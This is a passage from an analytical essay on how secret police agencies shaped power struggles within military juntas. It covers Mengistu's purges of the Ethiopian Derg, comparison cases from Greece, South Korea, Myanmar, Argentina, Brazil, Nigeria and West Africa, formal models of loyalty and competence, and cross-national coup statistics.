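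According to the writer René Lefort, whom Tiruneh cites, one member demanded on 16 July to know by what right Mengistu alone had decided to execute Aman and Sisay. Mengistu called for the man's arrest, but the Derg refused. In August the assembly asked Mengistu and Atnafu, the second vice-chairman, to leave the room because of their constant quarrels, and appointed fifteen men under Captain Moges Wolde-Michael to reorganize the government.

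The reformers' law of 29 December 1976 made Teferi head of state and commander-in-chief in fact as well as in name. It left Mengistu to chair the Council of Ministers, a much weaker body. The reformers also sent several of Mengistu's allies, including Teka Tulu, the head of intelligence, to the provinces or to political courses in Eastern Europe.

Two years after Aman's death, Mengistu lost an open contest with his colleagues even though Daniel was still on his side. In Svolik's terms, his dictatorship was still contested. Daniel's soldiers could kill individual members of the Derg, but that had alarmed the others enough to unite them against Mengistu.

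### The meeting of 3 February 1977

The reformers removed the head of intelligence but left Daniel in command of armed men at headquarters. They may have counted on his deputy, Major Yohannes Tiku, who supported them. They also let Mengistu remain first vice-chairman. That post gave him a seat on the Derg's committees, so he would have known when his rivals were going to meet.

On 3 February 1977 soldiers under Daniel seized Teferi and other members during a meeting. Captain Fikre Selassie Wogderess recalls in his memoir *The Revolution and Us* that the soldiers took him by mistake and locked him with the others in a dark garage in the compound. He says Daniel let him out before men with silenced automatic weapons shot the rest. Fikre Selassie was not a neutral witness, since he replaced one of the dead, Captain Alemayehu Haile, as secretary-general, but he had no obvious reason to invent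 his own arrest. The historian Jacob Wiebel, however, writes in *Let the Red Terror intensify* that Mengistu had his opponents shot during a session of the Derg's Standing Committee.

Daniel had seized the chairman for Mengistu. When Daniel's deputy, Yohannes, learned what had happened, he shot Daniel dead the same day and fatally wounded Dr. Senaye Likke, a political ally of Mengistu. Yohannes apparently tried to attack Mengistu too, but died before he could reach him.

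Accounts differ on how many people died. Tiruneh names seven dead Derg members, and the debriefing also lists seven, Teferi and six others. The deaths of Daniel, Senaye and Yohannes bring the total to ten. Another version, in which fifty-eight senior officers died in an hour-long gunfight, is unlikely given how few members the Derg lost. It began with 106 members and, according to the debriefing, still had 85 after the killings, so it had lost only about 21 in nearly three years, including the victims of earlier purges. The heavy gunfire that people in the capital heard may have come from Yohannes's attack, if the killers in the garage used silencers.

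The government said the dead men had been agents of the EPRP and of a conservative opposition group. It said the men's 47-page program contained plans to rehabilitate the EPRP, kidnap "progressives" and carry out a fascist coup. Tiruneh finds no evidence that the men intended to eliminate Mengistu's group or dismiss its members from the Derg. He thinks they wanted the Derg to treat the Marxist parties even-handedly.

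The Derg's own intelligence department had recommended that policy. A committee there had interviewed leaders of both parties, found that the EPRP resented the Derg's alliance with its rival, and advised the government to stay out of their quarrel. Mengistu's opponents were therefore probably acting on an intelligence report that he overrode.

Lefort thought Mengistu was reacting to speeches on 29 and 31 January, in which Teferi called for unity on the left without condemning the EPRP. Tiruneh believes Mengistu, Daniel and Senaye had planned the killings over a longer period. On either view, Mengistu's grievances were a published law and public speeches. None of these accounts names an informer who warned him of a plot, and Teka was abroad.

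Secrecy mattered, but more simply than the idea of an information monopoly suggests. Teferi's group had a supporter near the top of the Security Command, and even he seems to have learned of the plan only after the killings. A plan shared by a few men who already trust each other is hard to detect. Once Daniel's soldiers controlled the building, Teferi's legal authority as their commander-in-chief made little difference.

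### What Meles Maru knew

Captain Meles, a former aide to Teferi, was in West Africa with an official delegation on 3 February and decided not to return, so his account of the killings is second-hand. In his debriefing, he blamed Anatoli Ratanov, the Soviet ambassador, who had recently been visiting the Derg almost daily. He said Ratanov had won Mengistu over with the prospect of power and persuaded him to get rid of his personal enemies, including Sisay and Teferi's group.

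An officer seeking safety in West Germany had reason to stress Soviet influence. The report also dates the Derg's announcement of a Marxist-Leninist policy to December 1976, although the Derg had adopted its Marxist program that April. But Ratanov's frequent visits are plausible, since the Soviet Union became Mengistu's main ally within a year. Even if the whole story is true, it describes encouragement from Ratanov and mentions no intelligence about what Teferi was planning.

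The most useful part of the debriefing is a list that names 73 members. According to the list, 43 were in the provinces and had little political influence, ten were moderate and pro-American, and most of the remaining twenty supported Mengistu. If an aide could sort his colleagues this way, Mengistu could presumably do so without a secret police.

Some of the labels may be wrong. The list includes a Major Haddis among the moderates, probably the Major Hadis Tedla whom Tiruneh lists on the new Standing Committee after the purge. If so, either Meles misjudged him or Mengistu promoted a man with suspect views. Surveillance might have been more useful for questions like this, about how a quiet colleague would respond if invited to join a plot.

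The list also shows that at least half of the surviving members were far from the capital, which helps explain why nobody reversed the outcome in February as the assembly had reversed Mengistu's gains the previous year. The full Derg, now called the Congress, was supposed to oversee the chairman, but Tiruneh writes that it never held another proper meeting. About four gatherings were held in its name by mid-1978, attended only by members who were in Addis Ababa at the time.

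### Atnafu Abate, November 1977

Meles's debriefing, from the spring of 1977, suggested that Atnafu might be one of Mengistu's next victims. It described Atnafu as a worried opportunist with no significant following, and reported that Ratanov had spoken against him several times. Atnafu had become the Derg's only vice-chairman after the February killings. The reformers had put him in charge of arming and organizing the peasant militia, but Country Studies reports that Mengistu took over that responsibility after their deaths.

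Atnafu was executed on 13 November 1977. The official charges were that he had always been a reactionary and had ignored his colleagues' advice. Tiruneh thinks the real quarrel was about the Red Terror, a campaign of arrests, torture and public killings against the EPRP. Mengistu wanted to intensify it and extend it to the All-Ethiopia Socialist Movement, which he had fallen out with by then. Atnafu seems to have pleaded for moderation.

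Official reports attribute the decision to kill Atnafu to a meeting of the Congress, while other sources attribute it to Mengistu personally. Mengistu could have claimed legal authority either way, because a law of February 1977 let the chairman act against "counter-revolutionary elements". As with Aman, nobody needed to spy on Atnafu to learn his views, and there is no sign that a secret report led to his death. He had helped to found the Derg, but by November he had no troops and too few colleagues willing to defend him.

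### The East German connection

Atnafu's killing is the only one of these purges in which an improved secret service might have helped Mengistu. Wiebel writes in *The Ethiopian Red Terror* that the security services began working closely with their socialist counterparts in the second half of 1977. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, helped train, equip and restructure the secret services and the investigation department. By late 1977 opponents found that the authorities were tapping their telephones, had exposed their agents inside state institutions and were arresting their comrades in large numbers. In *Rethinking the Ethiopian Red Terror*, Wiebel and Admasie, who worked in the Stasi's archives, also date its close collaboration with the Derg from 1977.

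After Somalia invaded Ethiopia in July 1977, the Soviet Union abandoned the Somali government, its former client, and added airlifted weapons to its political support for Ethiopia. More than 16,000 Cuban soldiers joined the war, which Ethiopia won by February 1978. The victory gave Mengistu legitimacy as a defender of the country, which makes it harder to say how much of his later security he owed to better policing.

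A separate security ministry was created after these events began. In February 1977, intelligence and security were still departments of the Derg, each run by Derg members. The ministry later had its own minister, Colonel Tesfaye Woldeselassie. Wikipedia's *Central Revolutionary Investigation Department*, a weak source, dates that department, which picked targets for repression, to August 1978, after the worst of the Red Terror.

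Ethiopia therefore supports the claim about violence more than the claim about information. Mengistu had removed Aman, Sisay and Teferi before the Stasi began helping, and by then half of the Derg was in the provinces. The new services may have made his position safer, but they did not create it. Tiruneh argues that the Standing Committee obeyed Mengistu in later years because its members remembered what had happened to those who challenged him, and because he was ready to use his powers again. He would arrive with a decision already made, and the members would praise it.

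The Red Terror trials began after the regime fell in 1991. According to The Namibian, a court sentenced Tesfaye to death together with General Legesse Belayneh, who had run the Central Investigation Department. Witnesses described electric shocks and chemically treated cloths that caused temporary blindness. In December 2006 the Federal High Court convicted and sentenced fifty-five top officials, including Mengistu, in the main case.

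These cases are less useful for understanding the struggle inside the Derg, because the prosecutors defined the Red Terror as state violence against civilians from 1974 to 1991, which does not naturally include officers killing one another. Wiebel also criticizes the courts for assuming that the leadership had tight control. In the spring of 1977 the regime armed neighborhood squads that often pursued their own feuds, and it began to reassert control only in July. The ruler had absolute power over his colleagues but could not reliably control the men killing in his name.

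Participants' memoirs need at least as much caution. Mengistu's memoir puts the number of Red Terror victims at 2,000, although the Special Prosecutor's Office documented more than that by name.

### The generals in 1989

The security ministry faced its clearest test on 16 May 1989, when senior generals, including the army's chief of staff and the air force commander, tried to overthrow Mengistu just after he had left on a state visit to East Germany. They gathered at the Ministry of Defense in Addis Ababa, but loyal troops surrounded the building, and the attempt in the capital soon collapsed.

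The men the ministry had most reason to watch managed to agree on a plan, choose a day and assemble, more than a decade after the Stasi began its work in Ethiopia. The ministry's agents may have missed the plot. Some of them may instead have known and waited, either to catch everyone involved or to see who would win. Waiting to see who would win would have been a serious agency problem for Mengistu. The ministry may also have stopped earlier plots that left little trace, so one failure does not show that it was useless.

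These generals, unlike the delegates of 1974, commanded large forces, including an army in Eritrea that joined the revolt. But in the capital, as on 3 February 1977, the men trying to decide who would rule were in one building, and Mengistu's soldiers took control of it.

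## Comparison cases: divided intelligence services and security chiefs who turned on the ruler

Pinochet, Amin and Mengistu each had a secret police, and each prevailed over the officers who had started out with him. Looking only at these three makes a secret police seem a more reliable route to power than it is, because other rulers had comparable agencies and still lost power, sometimes to the man who ran the agency. Some juntas also quarreled for years without any member gaining sole control of intelligence.

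A ruler who relies on a secret police always has an agency problem, because the man best placed to uncover a plot can also hide his own. If the head of the secret police sounds out colleagues about a coup, any report of it goes to him. He also knows which telephones his men tap, where the ruler sleeps and who guards him. An officer who distrusts the security chief could warn the ruler directly, but the ruler would normally ask the chief to investigate.

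A second agency can watch the first, but this is an imperfect safeguard. Secret police are experts in counterespionage, and Scharpf and Gläßel's *Why Underachievers Dominate Secret Police Organizations* notes that parallel security forces often struggle to control them. In a junta, the leader also loses his information monopoly if the second agency answers to another member, or has two chiefs to worry about if it answers to him.

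### Why a ruler might choose a mediocre chief

The ruler can instead choose a chief who is unlikely to betray him. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modeled that choice in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). In *Dictators and Their Viziers, Absent and Present*, the political scientist Gehlbach calls theirs the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies. In the model, a vizier, the dictator's chief adviser, must decide whether to stay loyal when an enemy of the dictator tries to win him over. A competent vizier is better at judging whether the enemy will succeed, so he knows when betrayal would benefit him.

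As an invented example, suppose that half of the ruler's enemies are strong enough to win with the vizier's help and half are too weak to win at all. The vizier earns 50 by staying loyal. If he changes sides, he earns 80 when the enemy wins and loses 100 when the enemy fails. A competent vizier can tell the enemies apart, so he stays loyal against the weak ones and joins the strong ones, the only enemies against whom the ruler needs his loyalty. A mediocre vizier always stays loyal because he can't tell which enemies are strong and would lose 10 on average by changing sides.

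The ruler could keep the competent vizier by paying him more than 80. But a ruler who may soon fall cannot credibly promise future rewards, and in Egorov and Sonin's account weak and vulnerable dictators are the most likely to choose a mediocre vizier. The problem is especially difficult with a secret police chief, because the skill he needs to tell a serious plot from a hopeless one also helps him judge which plot to join.

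Egorov and Sonin later argued in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (2023) that repression makes losing power more dangerous for a ruler, which pushes him to put loyalty even further ahead of competence. If so, a ruler whose secret police kills for him would also be more careful about who runs it.

Scharpf and Gläßel describe two other views. Alexei Zakharov expects skilled agents to do nothing when the ruler is in danger, because they think any successor will need them. In R. Blake McMahon and Branislav Slantchev's model, a ruler always does best to hire skilled men and limit their resources, and he hires incompetent ones only by mistake. Nobody has tested these mechanisms directly, because they depend on things that are hard to measure, such as what a ruler believed about a man when he hired him.

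Gehlbach is working with Zhaotian Luo and Spencer Pantoja on a model in which the agent himself may stage a coup and become the ruler, whereas in Egorov and Sonin's model the threat comes from an outside enemy. An agent who takes power must then decide whom to hire, if anyone. Rulers generally choose moderately competent agents, and more competent rulers can risk hiring more competent agents. Some rulers hire nobody, either because they are too incompetent to trust that they could win a contest with a deputy or because they have so much to lose that buying a deputy's loyalty would cost more than his help is worth.

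Gehlbach gives Amin as the example of a ruler with no regular right-hand man. The description fits Amin only roughly, because Minawa came close to that role inside the State Research Bureau, though never across the whole government.

### Influence, bribes and the chief's effort

Even a chief who does not want to rule can use his position for his own benefit. In *Preventive Repression*, Dragu and Przeworski (2018) call it "politics" when the chief uses his influence to take some of the ruler's gains from power, for example by demanding ministries for his men. They call it "corruption" when he enriches himself without directly reducing the ruler's gains, for example by taking bribes from merchants.

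Dragu and Przeworski find that the ruler is more likely to survive, and both men are better off, when the chief's only temptation is politics than when the chief can choose between politics and corruption. This holds even though the ruler might be expected to prefer corruption, since the chief's political gains come out of the ruler's own share.

The reason is probably what each man loses if the ruler falls. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that hard work by the chief raises the ruler's chance of survival from 60% to 90%, and that the chief counts the effort as a loss of 10.

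- If the chief holds offices and influence worth 50, all of which he would lose with the ruler, hard work gains him 30% of 50, or 15. He works hard.
- If he has taken 50 in bribes and could keep half of it under a new government, only 25 is at risk. Hard work then gains him 7.5, so he neglects the job.

A ruler who expects neglect has less reason to reward his chief well, which may be why the chief also ends up worse off.

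So the DINA's quota of senior posts in Chilean ministries, which made Contreras look dangerously powerful, also tied him to Pinochet's survival. Amin's agents, who sold forged passports and stole from civilians, had less to lose if he fell. But a chief with enough influence may decide that he can do without the ruler, as the agent in Gehlbach's model can.

Dragu and Gieczewski (2024), in *Strength in Numbers?*, show in a formal model that higher security spending can coincide with lower repressive capacity when corruption and similar problems are severe enough. A ruler who spends more on security may therefore be less well protected.

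### Who joined Argentina's Battalion 601

The theories above concern the man at the top, but Argentina provides rare evidence about the officers below him. Intelligence Battalion 601 was an army unit at the center of the surveillance, detention and disappearance of thousands of people between 1975 and 1983, mostly under the military government that took power in March 1976. Scharpf and Gläßel combined the justice ministry's published list of the unit's officers with career records from more than 20 archives.

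The sample is all 4,287 army officers who graduated from the military academy between 1947 and 1975, of whom 152, or about 3.5%, served in the battalion. The main measure is each officer's position in his graduating class, on a scale from 0 for the best to 100 for the worst. An officer who came 31st in a class of 151 would score 20.

Scharpf and Gläßel then estimated how an officer's chance of joining the battalion changed with his class position. They controlled for his branch of the army, his age on entering the academy, the literacy rate of his home province, the length of his training and how much of it took place under earlier military governments. An average infantry officer had a 2.5% chance of joining if he was at the top of his class (margin of roughly 2% to 4%) and a 9% chance if he was at the bottom (5% to 14%). They call this a 360% increase, but 9% is 3.6 times 2.5%, which is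 an increase of 260%.

The paper's simplest equation implies that about two thirds of the battalion's officers would come from the bottom half of their classes, and about a third from the bottom fifth. This supports the title's claim that underachievers dominate. But even at the very bottom of the class, 91% of infantry officers never joined, and class rank explains only a small part of who did. Infantry officers, who tended to come from poorer families than cavalry officers, were also more likely to join, as were men who had trained under earlier military governments.

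Scharpf and Gläßel explain the pattern by the army's "up-or-out" rule, which forced officers to retire if they were repeatedly passed over for promotion. Men with poor academy results rarely got into the advanced schools that led to high rank, so they faced an early end to their careers. Secret police work offered them a way to stand out because abler officers had good reason to avoid it. The work could involve torture and murder, carried a stigma and wore people down. Brazilian officers who did it reported insomnia, fear and depression.

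The officers' later careers fit this account. Scharpf and Gläßel compared battalion officers with others who had similar academy results and had graduated at about the same time. The battalion officers stayed in the army an average of 16 months longer and retired at higher ranks. Inside the battalion, academy results no longer predicted promotion. During the battalion's first five years, commanders also tended to send weaker newcomers to Central Reunión, the department that carried out kidnappings.

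Scharpf and Gläßel infer loyalty from dependence rather than measuring it, on the grounds that an officer with no other prospects has reason to do what the regime wants. Their data do not fully separate men who volunteered from men the army wanted to be rid of. Officers could state a preference for a posting each year, but the general staff decided.

Whom such an officer serves also depends on who controls his promotion. The battalion belonged to the army and reported to the junta and the army command, so a captain who wanted promotion had to please his military superiors. If one junta leader controls promotions, as Pinochet did in Chile's army, ambitious officers have reason to serve him, but they may serve his successor if he loses that control.

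American embassy documents raise further doubt about how obedient the battalion was. In August 1980, an Argentine intelligence source told the embassy that the battalion's commander, Colonel Mucio, "presides over but does not rule", and that his subordinates did much as they wished and told him afterward. Osorio, in *New Documents Describe Key Death Squad Under Former Army Chief Galtieri*, summarizes this conversation and an embassy paper from the same month, which considered the hypothesis that the government had become the prisoner of army intelligence. Killing captured guerrillas without trial was no longer necessary for security and was damaging Argentina abroad, yet the government did not seem able to stop it.

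This account comes from one source and is a hypothesis. The two documents conflict on whether the battalion was involved in that year's coup in Bolivia. Still, agents whose careers depended on repression would have had a reason to continue after their superiors stopped needing it.

### Greece: the head of the military police

An officer of the Greek military police once said of its recruits, "We don't want clever people. We want mediocrities." The remark fits Egorov and Sonin's argument. Scharpf and Gläßel quote it from an Amnesty International report on the trial of the force's torturers.

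Brigadier Dimitrios Ioannidis, commander of the Greek military police (ESA), had taken part in the April 1967 coup that brought Colonel Georgios Papadopoulos and his colleagues to power. In 1973 Papadopoulos abolished the monarchy, became president and appointed a civilian prime minister to prepare elections. Hard-line officers thought he was giving up the regime's hold on power. That November the army crushed a student occupation of the Athens Polytechnic, and on 25 November Ioannidis overthrew Papadopoulos. He installed a general as president but held the real power himself.

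Ioannidis could not have overthrown Papadopoulos with military policemen alone, and he relied on army units to occupy Athens. But commanding the military police helped him conceal the plot, because they arrested and interrogated the regime's enemies, including disloyal officers, and were the force most likely to discover a conspiracy in the army. Papadopoulos also had no obvious reason to doubt Ioannidis, who had been on his side from the beginning.

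The military police did much of the work of a secret police, although they were not strictly one because they belonged to the army. Their commander lost his advantage in July 1974, when he backed a coup in Cyprus, Turkey invaded the island, and the regime in Athens collapsed within days.

### South Korea: a killing at dinner

Park Chung-hee took power in South Korea in a coup in May 1961, and his allies created the Korean Central Intelligence Agency (KCIA) within weeks. The agency combined foreign and domestic intelligence and had wide powers of arrest. By 1979 Park no longer shared power with a junta, so his case shows what can happen after a leader has won the struggle for control.

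Kim Jae-gyu, the KCIA's director at the time, came from the same area as Park and had been his classmate at the military academy. On 26 October 1979 Kim shot Park dead at a dinner in a KCIA compound in Seoul. He also shot Cha Ji-chul, the head of the presidential security service, and KCIA men killed several bodyguards.

Kim's motive is still disputed. He told the court that he had acted to restore democracy, while prosecutors argued that he wanted power for himself. He had also been losing a rivalry with Cha, who favored a harsher response to that month's protests in Busan and Masan. Kim could have both opposed that policy and feared for his job.

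The murder needed very few people, so the plan was almost impossible to detect. Park had agencies to watch his generals, but Kim ran the most powerful of them, chose the place and had his own men there. Taking over the government needed many more people, and Kim had not won them over. He went to army headquarters after the shooting, and soldiers arrested him within hours. The government hanged him in May 1980.

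Another security chief, Major General Chun Doo-hwan, gained the most. He led the Defense Security Command, the army's agency for watching soldiers, and took charge of investigating the murder, which let him question senior officers. On 12 December he had the army chief of staff, Chung Seung-hwa, arrested as a suspect, and troops loyal to him seized key points in Seoul. By the following April Chun was also acting director of the KCIA.

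Competition among Park's agencies did not protect him, but it affected who took power after him. Kim's agency was discredited, and Chun had a rival service, friends who commanded troops, and a legal pretext for arresting his superior, Chung. He needed those friends because Chung's supporters might otherwise have freed Chung.

### Myanmar: an intelligence chief without divisions

Lieutenant General Khin Nyunt belonged to the junta that took power in Myanmar in 1988 and headed its military intelligence service. The service watched officers as well as the opposition. It also negotiated ceasefires with ethnic armed groups and ran businesses, so by the time Khin Nyunt became prime minister in August 2003, he had his own network inside the state.

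Senior General Than Shwe led the junta, and he and his deputy, Maung Aye, controlled the field army. In October 2004 they removed Khin Nyunt. The government first attributed his removal to poor health, then charged him with corruption, dissolved his intelligence organization and jailed many of its officers. He spent more than seven years under house arrest.

Khin Nyunt lost power even though he had more information than anyone else in the junta, presumably including some that would have embarrassed the generals who removed him. He did not control the regional commands, and his files were little use once soldiers had surrounded the offices that held them. Beria had lost to the rest of the Politburo in much the same way.

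The service's businesses probably weakened him further. They competed with other officers' businesses and made it easy for Than Shwe to bring corruption charges. In Dragu and Przeworski's model, corruption makes an agency neglect its ruler, but in Myanmar it also made the agency easier to attack.

Khin Nyunt's fall also shows that a ruler can survive destroying his main intelligence service. Than Shwe replaced it with a new military security body and stayed in power until 2011. Pinochet had taken a similar risk when he dissolved the DINA.

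### Argentina: three services and no caudillo

The Argentine commanders had tried to prevent any one of them from becoming dominant. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Inner Workings of Dictatorship*, the three service chiefs agreed while planning the 1976 coup to limit rivalry between the services and allow no caudillo, a military chief who makes himself a popular political leader. General Jorge Videla of the army became president. Admiral Emilio Massera led the navy, and Brigadier Orlando Agosti led the air force. They divided the ministries among the services, and the navy got foreign affairs.

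Intelligence was harder to divide. On paper, the army had a strong position, because every conventional intelligence agency had to pass its information to the army's Battalion 601. Army, navy, air force and federal police officers worked together in task forces at the battalion's headquarters. But the navy also ran one of the largest secret detention centers, at its Mechanics School in Buenos Aires. An intelligence source told the American embassy in April 1980 that the navy was holding a woman who had disappeared, while the army held other prisoners at Campo de Mayo. The services shared some information but kept their own prisoners, which gave them separate sources of intelligence.

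Massera soon tried to remove Videla and looked for help in Washington. *Una dictadura fragmentada* (Avenburg, 2015) traces this through American diplomatic cables. In December 1976 Massera told a visiting American official, Charles Bray, that Videla was weak and that a hard-line general would soon replace him with the support of the navy and air force. He said the new government would respect human rights more, but an American diplomat at the meeting doubted this.

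In January 1977 Massera repeated the message to Ambassador Robert Hill and named three generals as possible presidents, including Leopoldo Galtieri. Hill thought it unlikely that Videla's fellow officers would remove him. Massera was clearly not very afraid of the president's secret police, since he told a foreign embassy about his plans himself.

Rival commanders also used kidnapping against people close to Videla's camp. The following cases come from Avenburg's account.

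| 1977 | Victim | Connection to Videla's camp |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the year | Oscar Smith, leader of the electricity workers' union; disappeared | Videla's labor minister was negotiating with him |
| 18 July | Héctor Hidalgo Solá, ambassador to Venezuela; disappeared | He had helped arrange Videla's visit there and favored a return to civilian politics |
| July | Ricardo Yofre, a presidential aide; survived a bomb at his house | He planned Videla's foreign trips |
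| 8 September | Alfredo Bravo, leader of a teachers' union; later released | Men under the Buenos Aires provincial police chief seized him while Videla was in Washington to meet President Carter |

Bravo later testified that while his interrogators tortured him, they insulted Videla, saying he lacked the courage to run the country. Videla was in Washington and had to contact his ministers from there to try to arrange Bravo's release. In July the American diplomat Maxwell Chaplin had already reported that groups in the military and security forces were using violence for reasons of internal politics.

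Avenburg argues that the hard-liners wanted to stop Videla from making concessions to the Carter government or opening talks with civilian politicians. This explanation fits the timing well but calls for some caution. In 1976 the whole junta had agreed to present Videla as a moderate who could not control his men, so that the government could deny responsibility for the disappearances. American diplomats heard this story repeatedly and often believed it, so some of the division described in their cables was staged. Yofre, one of Avenburg's sources, also belonged to Videla's camp and had reason to stress its weakness.

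Bravo's testimony is harder to explain that way, since his torturers had no reason to put on an act for him. The Hidalgo Solá case is less certain. The Nation's *Secret US Intelligence Files Provide History’s Verdict on Argentina’s Dirty War* quotes a prediction in an intelligence file that suspicion would fall on military hard-liners, whom Hidalgo Solá had angered by receiving an ousted labor leader, but this does not show who abducted him.

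Dividing armed force and intelligence among the services seems to have protected the commanders. The victims in the table were all civilians. No service chief could have another arrested without risking a fight between their services, so they attacked each other's friends instead. This made policy incoherent and did nothing to protect the public. A junta whose members each have their own secret prisons may prevent personal rule and still be extremely violent.

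Massera never displaced Videla, who completed his term in March 1981. In December 1981 Galtieri, the army commander, pushed out Videla's successor, General Roberto Viola. Osorio reports that an embassy chart from February 1980 shows the chain of command of Battalion 601's operations center leading directly up to Galtieri. The battalion may have helped him become president, but a simpler explanation is that he commanded the whole army, and the junta system had always let the army's commander claim the presidency. Galtieri fell in June 1982 after Argentina lost the Falklands War.

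### Brazil: an agency that came with the presidency

Brazil's generals took power in 1964 and created the National Information Service (SNI) a few months later. The SNI reported to the president, who was always a general, and placed its own men in ministries and state companies. The army, navy and air force each kept a separate intelligence center, so although the president had the most information about the government, the services had their own sources.

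The SNI served each president in turn. Five generals held the presidency between 1964 and 1985, and none used the agency to stay in office. The officer corps expected each president to leave at the end of his term, and a president who refused would have had to persuade commanders whom the SNI did not control.

The agency did help its own directors. Two of the five presidents, Emílio Médici and João Figueiredo, had run the SNI. President Ernesto Geisel chose Figueiredo as his successor, but the army minister, Sylvio Frota, also had supporters. Geisel dismissed Frota in October 1977, and the regional commanders accepted the decision. The SNI's reports may have helped Geisel predict this, but his legal power to dismiss a minister and the commanders' loyalty are enough to explain the result.

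Scharpf and Gläßel take the word "monster", which they use for secret police that escape control, from the political scientist Alfred Stepan. General Golbery do Couto e Silva, who founded Brazil's SNI, is said to have used the same word for the agency. Even so, Brazil's military government killed far fewer people than Argentina's. Greitens's *Coercive Institutions and State Violence Under Authoritarianism* (2013) gives annual figures of 18 deaths in Brazil and 1,280 in Argentina.

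Greitens argues that fragmented security services are more violent because they compete and lack the intelligence to choose targets carefully. That could explain part of the gap, but the agencies' formal organization cannot settle the question, because both countries had a central agency alongside the services' own agencies, and Argentina's government also faced larger armed movements.

### Nigeria: officers who resented the watching

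Major General Muhammadu Buhari became Nigeria's head of state after a coup on 31 December 1983. He governed with a Supreme Military Council and relied heavily on the National Security Organization (NSO), which detained journalists, politicians and other critics. The NSO also watched his fellow officers, including members of the council, and this became one of the growing grievances within the army.

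On 27 August 1985 the army chief of staff, Major General Ibrahim Babangida, removed Buhari without bloodshed. The new government publicized conditions in the NSO's cells, and in 1986 Babangida split the organization into three agencies. The split was a sensible precaution, because he had just seen how much resentment a single agency could cause and might have to fear its next director.

Among these cases, this one most clearly supports the objection that surveillance provokes coups. But Babangida and his allies gained by presenting themselves as victims of the NSO, and Buhari later said that they had acted because he was about to punish corrupt officers. The two explanations may describe the same events, since an officer under investigation for corruption would naturally complain of being watched.

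The NSO also failed to save Buhari, whatever it knew. It could frighten his colleagues, but it was a civilian organization with no troops to stop them when they acted. The army had its own intelligence service, and Babangida, as chief of staff, had a large say in who commanded which units.

### Mali, Burkina Faso, Niger and Guinea

Soldiers took power in these four West African countries between 2020 and 2023, and their governments repeated some of the older patterns.

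Of these cases, Mali most clearly had a junta. Five colonels led the coup of August 2020. One of them, Assimi Goïta, became head of state, and another, Modibo Koné, took over state security. Koné therefore belonged to the ruling group, as Khin Nyunt did in Myanmar, and had more standing than a subordinate such as Contreras. In August 2025 the government arrested dozens of soldiers, including Generals Abass Dembélé and Néma Sagara, and accused them of plotting with foreign help. Neither general was one of the five. The arrests show that the state could act against senior officers, but not whether Goïta could use Koné's agency against the other founding members, or Koné could use it against Goïta.

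In Burkina Faso, Captain Ibrahim Traoré overthrew another officer, Lieutenant Colonel Paul-Henri Damiba, in September 2022, eight months after Damiba's own coup. Traoré's government has since said it foiled several plots, including one in April 2025. Such announcements are weak evidence about surveillance, because a government may discover a real plot, exaggerate loose talk or invent a charge against someone it wants to remove.

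Counterweight forces can turn on the ruler, as they did in Niger and Guinea. General Abdourahamane Tiani commanded Niger's presidential guard when he overthrew President Mohamed Bazoum in July 2023. Colonel Mamady Doumbouya led the special forces, one of Guinea's best-armed units, when they overthrew President Alpha Condé in September 2021.

Doumbouya later turned on a close colleague, General Sadiba Koulibaly, a former chief of the general staff who was widely regarded as the junta's number two. In June 2024 a military court sentenced Koulibaly to five years in prison for desertion and illegal possession of weapons, and he died in custody that month. He had lost his command in 2023 and gone abroad as a diplomat, so he had no troops to protect him when he was arrested. Amin had also used foreign postings to separate officers from their troops.

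In the six older cases, whoever came out ahead had army units behind him, whether or not he also had the agency.

| Case | Who controlled the agency | Did rivals keep their own? | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greece, 1973 | Ioannidis, as head of the military police | Yes; a separate central intelligence service existed | Ioannidis, until July 1974 |
| South Korea, 1979 | Kim Jae-gyu, for Park | Yes; the army's security command and the presidential security service | Chun, head of the army's security command |
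| Myanmar, 2004 | Khin Nyunt, a junta member | Nothing comparable, but they controlled the field army | Than Shwe |
| Argentina, 1976–83 | The army command | Yes; the navy and air force | No lasting winner; the army kept the presidency |
| Brazil, 1964–85 | Each president in turn | Yes; all three services | No single officer; five generals held the presidency |
| Nigeria, 1985 | Buhari's government | Yes; army intelligence | Babangida, the army chief of staff |

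## Statistics across dictatorships: secret police, coups and personal rule

Case studies cannot show how often a secret police protects its ruler, partly because historians write most about the agencies that ended dramatically. Some political scientists therefore list dictatorships year by year, note which had a secret police, and compare how many coup attempts followed. Others score how much power each ruler held alone.

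No dataset records whether one member of a junta used a secret police agency against another. Researchers measure related things, and their data can miss a ruler's success against his colleagues. For example, a list of coup attempts would not include Pinochet forcing Leigh off the junta in 1978.

### Fewer coup attempts

For his doctoral thesis at the University of Essex, *The Shield & Sword of the State?*, Choulis (2021) compiled a worldwide list of secret police and matched it with an existing record of coup attempts in dictatorships from 1950 to 2010. The data cover 4,429 country-years, each representing one country in one year. A secret police existed in 1,512 of them (34%), and 55 of the 117 autocracies had one at some point. Someone attempted a coup in 6.1% of country-years.

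He then estimated how having a secret police changed the odds of a coup attempt, holding other factors constant. All four of his main models account for the time since the last coup.

| Also held constant | Country-years | Coefficient | Odds ratio | Fall in yearly risk, in percentage points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 4,386 | −0.838 | 0.43 | – |
| Military spending, income, and recent changes in both | 2,553 | −0.777 | 0.46 | 4.0 (1.1 to 6.9) |
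| The same, plus army size and political instability | 2,481 | −0.853 | 0.43 | 4.4 (1.4 to 7.4) |
| The same, plus rival ground forces | 2,016 | −0.617 | 0.54 | 2.7 (0.5 to 4.8) |

The coefficients are on a logarithmic scale, so raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power −0.853 gives the odds ratio, 0.43. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. So in a dictatorship with a secret police, the odds of a coup attempt in a given year were 43% of the odds in a similar dictatorship without one.

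Given an overall average of 6.1%, that odds ratio implies a yearly risk of roughly 7.5% without a secret police and 3.4% with one. If the yearly risk stayed the same for ten years, a ruler without a secret police would have a 54% chance of facing at least one coup attempt, against 29% for a ruler with one. The estimate is imprecise, because the 95% range for the odds ratio runs from 0.25 to 0.72.

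Rival ground forces, such as a presidential guard, had no detectable effect on the number of coup attempts in the last model, which supports the view that a secret police contributes something a guard regiment does not. Choulis also found that having a secret police made no difference to whether a coup succeeded once it had begun. Both results would be expected if the agency's work is to stop plotters from recruiting one another.

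### Whether the agency deserves the credit

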